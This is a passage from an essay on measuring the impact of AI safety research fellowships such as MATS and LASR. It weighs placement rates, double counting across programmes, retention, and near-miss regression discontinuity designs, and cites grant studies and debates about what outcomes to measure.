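Several people who replied to the audit pointed out that a fellowship could be useful even if all its fellows would have found jobs without it. Selective programmes reject most of their applicants, so an employer who sees such a programme on a CV can do less screening. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real service, regardless of its effect on the number of people in the field.

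The recommendation a fellow gets from a fellowship may have quite a large effect on whether they are hired. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Many organisations had too few senior people to train a newcomer and could not risk a bad hire. A fellowship lets somebody watch the candidate do research for three months.

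Some interviewees thought three months was still too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let employers screen four or five times as many people. If fellowships were useful mainly for screening, the short trials might well be better value.

Screening also makes placement rates harder to interpret. Once employers treat a fellowship as a filter, the people it rejects may find it harder to get hired than if the fellowship didn't exist. Part of the gap in placement rates between fellows and rejected applicants would then come from the harm done by rejection.

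### One job, two fellowships

More than one programme can count the same placement. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards. If someone completes two fellowships and then gets a job, both programmes can truthfully report it, so a funder who adds up their placements will count that person twice.

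Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another programme. One reader suggested, more generously, that some people need three months to change career and others need six. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, and Clay suggests that ERA may be an earlier step than its reputation implies. A programme that counts another fellowship as a move into AI safety work would report a much higher placement rate than one that counts only jobs.

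Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, and that about 30 people were at leading AI companies outside their dedicated safety teams. He made the 80% estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work. The sample includes only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn. Those who left the field have less reason to mention it, so the estimate is probably too high. His estimate of the share who did several fellowships is probably too low, since people often leave the less prestigious ones off their profiles.

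### If junior researchers are not scarce

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek's 2026 review of published work on hiring in the field, reports that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should graduate from research programmes in 2026. If 80% of them found work in AI safety, the field would have to take on 1,600 to 2,000 people from one year's programmes. Żurek could not find a reasonably reliable estimate of how many people work in the field, but she describes it as young and small. Most likely, either the placement rate at MATS is well above the average, or many of those fellows already work in the field or will go on to another fellowship.

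Żurek concludes that the field has strong pipelines for young researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. The MATS interviews support this. Even when an organisation has the money to hire, each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. MATS's evidence is more credible here because it goes against the programme's obvious interest in describing trained juniors as scarce. If an employer has one junior post and three strong candidates, a fellowship that gets its alumnus hired has probably affected who does the work far more than how much gets done.

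A long queue of applicants may still contain few people an employer can use. The interviewees said organisations mostly hire people who need little supervision. If a fellowship turns a promising beginner into someone like that, it has supplied the kind of person employers are short of. Some of today's juniors will also supervise others in a few years, although the interviewees expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

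Żurek cautions that she had been around AI safety for only four months when she published her review, and that much of her information came from a handful of organisations, including MATS. There is very little direct evidence on the second part of the test. The closest Thomas-Walters found came from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 headhunting placements where the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. Even in those cases, the employer's next candidate might have been just as good.

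I think, as Żurek does, that the kind of job matters. She says research managers and senior operations staff are especially hard to find, and reports that nearly half of the AI company jobs on one specialist board required information security skills. A programme that filled 20 such jobs might add more to the field than one that put 40 juniors into research teams with plenty of applicants. But three months of research is poor preparation for most of these jobs.

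### After the job starts

LASR reports that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work" in AI safety, which could include someone who left after six months. MATS has described about 80% of its alumni as working in the field, which is a stricter measure because the figure should fall when people leave.

How long people stay can greatly change the estimated benefit. In the invented example, the 15 added people contribute 75 years of work if they all stay for five years, but 22.5 years if they stay for 18 months on average. The lower figure is slightly less than the fellowship gained by getting the other 70 people started sooner.

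Nobody seems to have published how long fellowship alumni stay, but there are some signs of strain. In 2026, Hazell cited a survey of around 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 59% reported burnout and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The respondents chose to take part, and considering leaving is not the same as leaving. Still, if placements are counted on the day of hiring, someone who later burns out under a bad manager, or who moves to a city where their partner can't settle, counts as a success.

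Poor fit is even harder to see from outside. One respondent to the MATS survey probably would not have gone into technical research without the programme, but was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. That person passes the first part of Thomas-Walters's test. Another fellow might discover within three months that research doesn't suit them and go back to software engineering. That would lower the placement rate, even though it would spare an employer a bad hire and the fellow a few unhappy years.

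## What could programmes measure instead?

Funders want to know what a fellowship caused, which requires comparing fellows with similar people who didn't take part. They also want an outcome that tracks research impact more closely than papers and jobs do. The first is probably easier to measure, because selective fellowships reject most of their applicants and usually still have those applicants' scores and contact details.

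### Near-miss applicants as a comparison group

Thomas-Walters recommends regression discontinuity, a study design that compares applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. If a fellowship scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70, people who scored 71 are probably about as able and motivated as people who scored 69, since a different reviewer could easily have swapped their scores. If far more of those who scored 71 are working in AI safety 18 months later, the fellowship is probably the reason.

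An analyst would first decide which outcome to measure and when, then look up that outcome for every applicant. They would then fit a line on each side of the cutoff to show how the placement rate rises with the score. The gap between the two lines at 70 is the estimated effect. Finally, they would check whether anything the fellowship couldn't have changed, such as earlier publications, also jumps at 70. If it does, the applicants on either side of the cutoff already differed before the fellowship.

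Suppose the placement rate rises from 40% for applicants who score 50 to 60% for those just below the cutoff, then jumps to 72% just above it and reaches 90% at a score of 100. If applicants are spread evenly over those scores, 81% of the people admitted and 50% of the people rejected would find work in the field. The jump at the cutoff is only 12 points, so most of that 31-point gap exists because stronger applicants do better anyway.

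Some people turn down their offers, and a few from below the cutoff may take their places. A simple division corrects for this:

effect of taking part = jump in placement rate ÷ jump in participation rate

If participation jumps by 80 points at the cutoff rather than 100, the effect is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 points.

### How well can anyone judge early promise?

The design depends on small differences in score meaning very little. Thomas-Walters cites data that Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, collected from a senior colleague who looked back at 60 junior researchers and compared early ratings of their promise with later ones. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37, so the early ratings were about right on average but often wrong about individuals. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly half of the ratings changed by more than one point and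 about one in seven by more than two. The two researchers who did best were first rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

How bad this is depends on how widely the ratings were spread. If their standard deviation was 2 at both times, the early and later ratings would correlate at about 0.77, which is impressive. If it was 1.5, the correlation would be 0.58. In either case, the ratings wouldn't help much in choosing between two applicants half a point apart.

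MATS's unsigned analysis, *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, reports a correlation of only 0.05 between 87 applicants' application scores and their results on a work test that Anthropic designed. These applicants had all done well enough to reach the test, which would weaken any correlation. MATS calls fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork".

### Why one cohort isn't enough

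A simpler study would compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, without the fitted lines. The table shows how precise this comparison would be if 80% of the fellows and 65% of the near-misses found work in the field.

| People in each group | 95% interval for the 15-point difference |
|---|---|
| 15 | −17 to 47 points |
| 60 | −1 to 31 points |
| 120 | 4 to 26 points |
| 300 | 8 to 22 points |

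With 60 people in each group, the data would be compatible both with a fellowship that has no effect and with one that gets about 31 more people into the field for every 100 places. A result that isn't statistically significant therefore wouldn't show that the programme doesn't work. LASR would need about 20 cohorts to reach 300 fellows, even if all of them counted as close to the cutoff. Fitting the two lines would require even more people.

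Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling results from several programmes, which would give a more precise average but might hide a weak programme among strong ones. The analysis would also have to compare applicants within the same programme and round, because reviewers' standards differ between programmes and change over time.

### What happened with grants and fellowships elsewhere

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used this design to study Dutch grants of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The funder ranked applicants and gave grants strictly in that order. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

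| Later outcome | Just above the cutoff | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also collected about €180,000 more in research funding, not counting the original grant. But Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or h-index, so the grant improved careers without measurably improving research. Part of the career gap arose because losers stopped applying, so the gap reflects discouragement among losers as well as the benefit of winning. A fellowship study would have the same difficulty separating these effects.

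The Dutch effect may be unusually large. A later replication covered 14 programmes from six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers won later funding, but among applicants near the cutoff the figures were 20% and 18%. A funder who looked only at the overall gap would have greatly overestimated the grants' effect.

Other studies disagree about research output. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examines every application for these awards from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000, and estimates that an award led to about one more publication over five years, an increase of 20%. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, which studies UK grants, reports more research income but no other difference in academic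 output overall, although women who won grants did gain citations. A grant mainly gives a researcher time, whereas a fellowship also provides a mentor and colleagues, so none of these results is a forecast for MATS or LASR.

The NIH estimate is disputed too. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, argue that regression discontinuity isn't valid for these awards because NIH staff weigh reviewers' scores against each institute's priorities and may fund an application with a worse score over one with a better score. Heggeness and colleagues instead matched winners with rejected applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds, and estimated that an award raised the chance of winning later NIH research funding by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. Matching can't account for differences missing from the records, such as what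 the staff saw in an application.

MATS also selects in stages. For summer 2026, an AI-generated score based on application materials helped decide which applicants, about 600 in all, mentors would consider and then rank. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* covers the empirical research track, where 19% of the lowest-scoring tenth of this group got offers, compared with 38% of the highest-scoring tenth. The rate didn't rise steadily in between, and was 2% in the fourth tenth and 28% in the fifth.

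If passing the AI-scored stage raised someone's chance of taking part by 19 percentage points, a true effect of 15 points would appear as a jump of about 3 points at that stage. Detecting the smaller jump would take roughly 28 times as many people as detecting the full effect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. It would be better to compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first people on the waiting list. MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list that summer, so a few rounds might be enough for a useful study.

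### Objections to the near-miss study

Regression discontinuity estimates the effect on people who barely got in, which may be very different from the effect on the best fellows. An organiser at ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, said the organisation runs each one mainly for the top 3 of about 15 participants, who may well have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing applicants near the admission cutoff would not measure the effect on those three.

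Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the programme may make the most difference for applicants near the admission cutoff. That is plausible for jobs but less convincing for organisations such as Apollo, which Hobbhahn credits MATS with making possible. Thomas-Walters accepts that the estimate is better suited to deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than to deciding whether the programme should exist.

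The same organiser pointed out that some cutoffs are absolute standards. If 15 out of 100 applicants are good enough, the bootcamp takes 15, but it would have taken 25 if 25 had been good enough. The design can still work, because it needs the 15th and 16th applicants to be alike, and the organiser expects that they usually are. It would be a more serious problem if reviewers moved their favourites above the cutoff.

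Some rejected applicants join other fellowships. Suppose any fellowship raises the chance of a job placement by 20 percentage points, and half of the narrowly rejected applicants join an equally good one. The measured difference between accepted and narrowly rejected applicants would be only 10 points. That is the right figure for a funder deciding whether to pay for one more place at MATS, but it would badly understate what fellowships achieve together.

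The study need not be expensive, since most of the outcomes are public. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using their scores in research. They should also publish the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a programme could analyse the data privately and release the results only if they were favourable.

### Should a fellowship admit people by lottery?

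One person who replied to the audit, drawing on experience in global health, proposed that MATS randomise admission among its best applicants for one round. The admitted and rejected applicants would then be alike on average, even in ways that application forms don't record, and the comparison could include strong applicants as well as marginal ones.

The proposer admitted that it could seem harsh to reject the top candidate by chance at a critical point in their career. Another participant thought a lottery would be fair if MATS announced it in advance and the ranking was mostly noise, and suggested certificates for people who qualified but lost the draw. Kidd mainly objected that a lottery would be bad for mentors. He also doubted that the answer would change much of what MATS does.

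A much smaller lottery might avoid most of that drawback. Mentors who couldn't choose between two applicants for their last place could flip a coin, so nobody would work with a fellow they didn't want. If 50 mentors did this in each round, three rounds would give 150 admitted applicants and 150 rejected ones. With groups of that size, an estimated effect of 15 points would have an interval of about 5 to 25 points. The lottery would still cover only close calls, but it wouldn't depend on anyone's scoring formula.

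### Two assessments that programmes have published

ML4Good and AI Safety Camp are examples of what a programme can measure without a comparison group. ML4Good runs funded eight-day residential bootcamps with a technical track and a governance track. For its impact assessment, it chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps ran. This makes it harder to pick whichever result looks best, although staff may already have known roughly how their alumni were doing. ML4Good also tried to estimate how the alumni who didn't reply had fared.

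The outside assessors of AI Safety Camp looked for participants whose involvement in AI safety research rose sharply afterwards. They found apparent cases but couldn't tell how many of these people had needed the camp. A comparison group would have helped. If involvement rose by 30 points among participants and by 20 among similar people who didn't attend, the camp's estimated effect would be 10 points.

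### What to measure once the comparison is fair

Even a perfect study of placements would not show research impact. If it proved that a fellowship adds 15 people to AI safety for every 100 it admits, a funder still wouldn't know whether those 15 do anything that reduces the risks from AI. The Dutch grants, for example, had a clear effect on careers but no visible effect on research output.

Thomas-Walters prefers to measure whether people work full-time in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. This excludes people who leave after a short contract, and it's easy to look up. But fellows may be more likely than rejected applicants to describe similar work as "AI safety", so whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know who was admitted. Measuring at a single date can also mislead. *Early-career setback and future career impact* reports that scientists who narrowly missed NIH funding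 received $0.29 million less from the NIH over the next five years than those who narrowly won it, but that the gap disappeared in the following five years.

Time to first job fits MATS's goal of getting people into the field quickly, and it is just as easy to collect. But the analyst has to include people who never find a job. Otherwise, a fellowship that helps weaker candidates get jobs after a long search will look worse, because they raise the average wait among those hired. Reporting the share of fellows with a job after 3, 6, 12 and 18 months would be better. Even then, a programme scores higher when fellows take the first available job than when they start a PhD or hold out for something more useful.

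To learn whether a hire added anything, someone has to ask the employer. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. This would take a manager a few minutes. Managers may exaggerate how much better their choice was, so it would also help to collect harder evidence, such as how long the post was vacant and whether the employer had to advertise it again.

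#### Judging the research itself

Blind expert rating comes closer to measuring research impact than any job measure does. A panel would read finished work without knowing who wrote it or which programme it came from, and rate how much it could reduce the risks from AI. Unlike conference reviewers, the panel could give a low score to an excellent paper on an unimportant question. Kidd mentioned a similar measure, a panel's assessment of fellows' final research, as a possible early sign of impact.

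Having experts rate projects blind would take a lot of their scarce time. If three experts each spent two hours on each of 120 projects, they would need 720 hours in total, or 18 working weeks. Blinding would often fail because the field is small and many experts would already have seen the work online. Applicants who narrowly missed a place may have no finished work to rate, and leaving out those who have none would make the rejected group look better than it was.

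Experts might also disagree too much for their ratings to be useful. MATS compared reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans with mentors' ratings of the same fellows, and the correlations in three cohorts were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. This is only indirect evidence of disagreement, because the reviewers rated plans and the mentors rated people. Averaging several experts' ratings would make them more reliable. If one expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.3, the average of three experts' ratings would have a reliability of 0.56, and the average of five would have 0.68. A programme should have two separate panels rate the same sample of projects before it relies on either panel's ratings.

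Averaging experts' ratings doesn't settle what the experts ought to value. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that the typical MATS participant had been getting worse for several cohorts and that half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. The post's author, who helped MATS to grow, disagreed, replying that mentors' ratings, placements and coding scores had consistently improved. According to MATS, average mentor ratings barely changed over four cohorts, ranging from 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10. But the two mostly disagreed about how much a fellow's grasp of AI strategy matters compared with skill at running experiments. A panel of people like Habryka and a panel of typical MATS mentors could each be reliable and still rank the same cohort very differently.

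Programmes could record documented cases of someone acting on the research, which would avoid some of this disagreement. An AI company might adopt a fellow's test before releasing a model, or a government might cite the work in a rule. That's stronger evidence than a citation in another paper. But tracing use takes time, companies keep much of what they use confidential, and fellows whose supervisors work at a company can get their work adopted more easily. The measure would also favour work on problems that companies already want to solve, and it would count a test that a company uses even if the test gives false reassurance.

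#### Founders and people who don't do research

The case for counting new organisations is that one founder can create jobs for many researchers. *AI safety undervalues founders*, whose author declares a conflict of interest as a founder, argues that the field gives researchers more status than the people who build organisations. Applications to become a MATS fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year, but the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. On this view, the field needs more places for people to work, and programmes that count only papers give no credit to those who create such places.

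Habryka also wants more people to start organisations, but he doubts that the field should encourage founders in general. He expects many young founders to end up selling training environments to AI companies, which he thinks would probably make things worse. The author replied that only two such start-ups had come out of AI safety so far, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. Either way, counting new organisations would give a valuable research group and a harmful company the same weight. So few fellows start organisations that one cohort's total is also mostly luck, and several programmes may have helped the same founder. A short account of what each organisation had done after two or three years would be more useful.

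Paper counts also leave out operations staff, policy advisers and managers, though placement rates can include them. A fellowship judged by its publications has little reason to admit someone who would be a mediocre researcher but an excellent head of operations. By one count, only three of more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships are for people who don't want to do research, and those three each accept no more than 2% of their applicants.

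Some people who hire for the field see less of a problem. One argued that it's easier to teach a technical person to manage than to teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set priorities. If so, research fellowships may be a decent route into leadership. Programmes could help settle this by reporting placements by role and asking employers how their alumni perform in jobs outside research.
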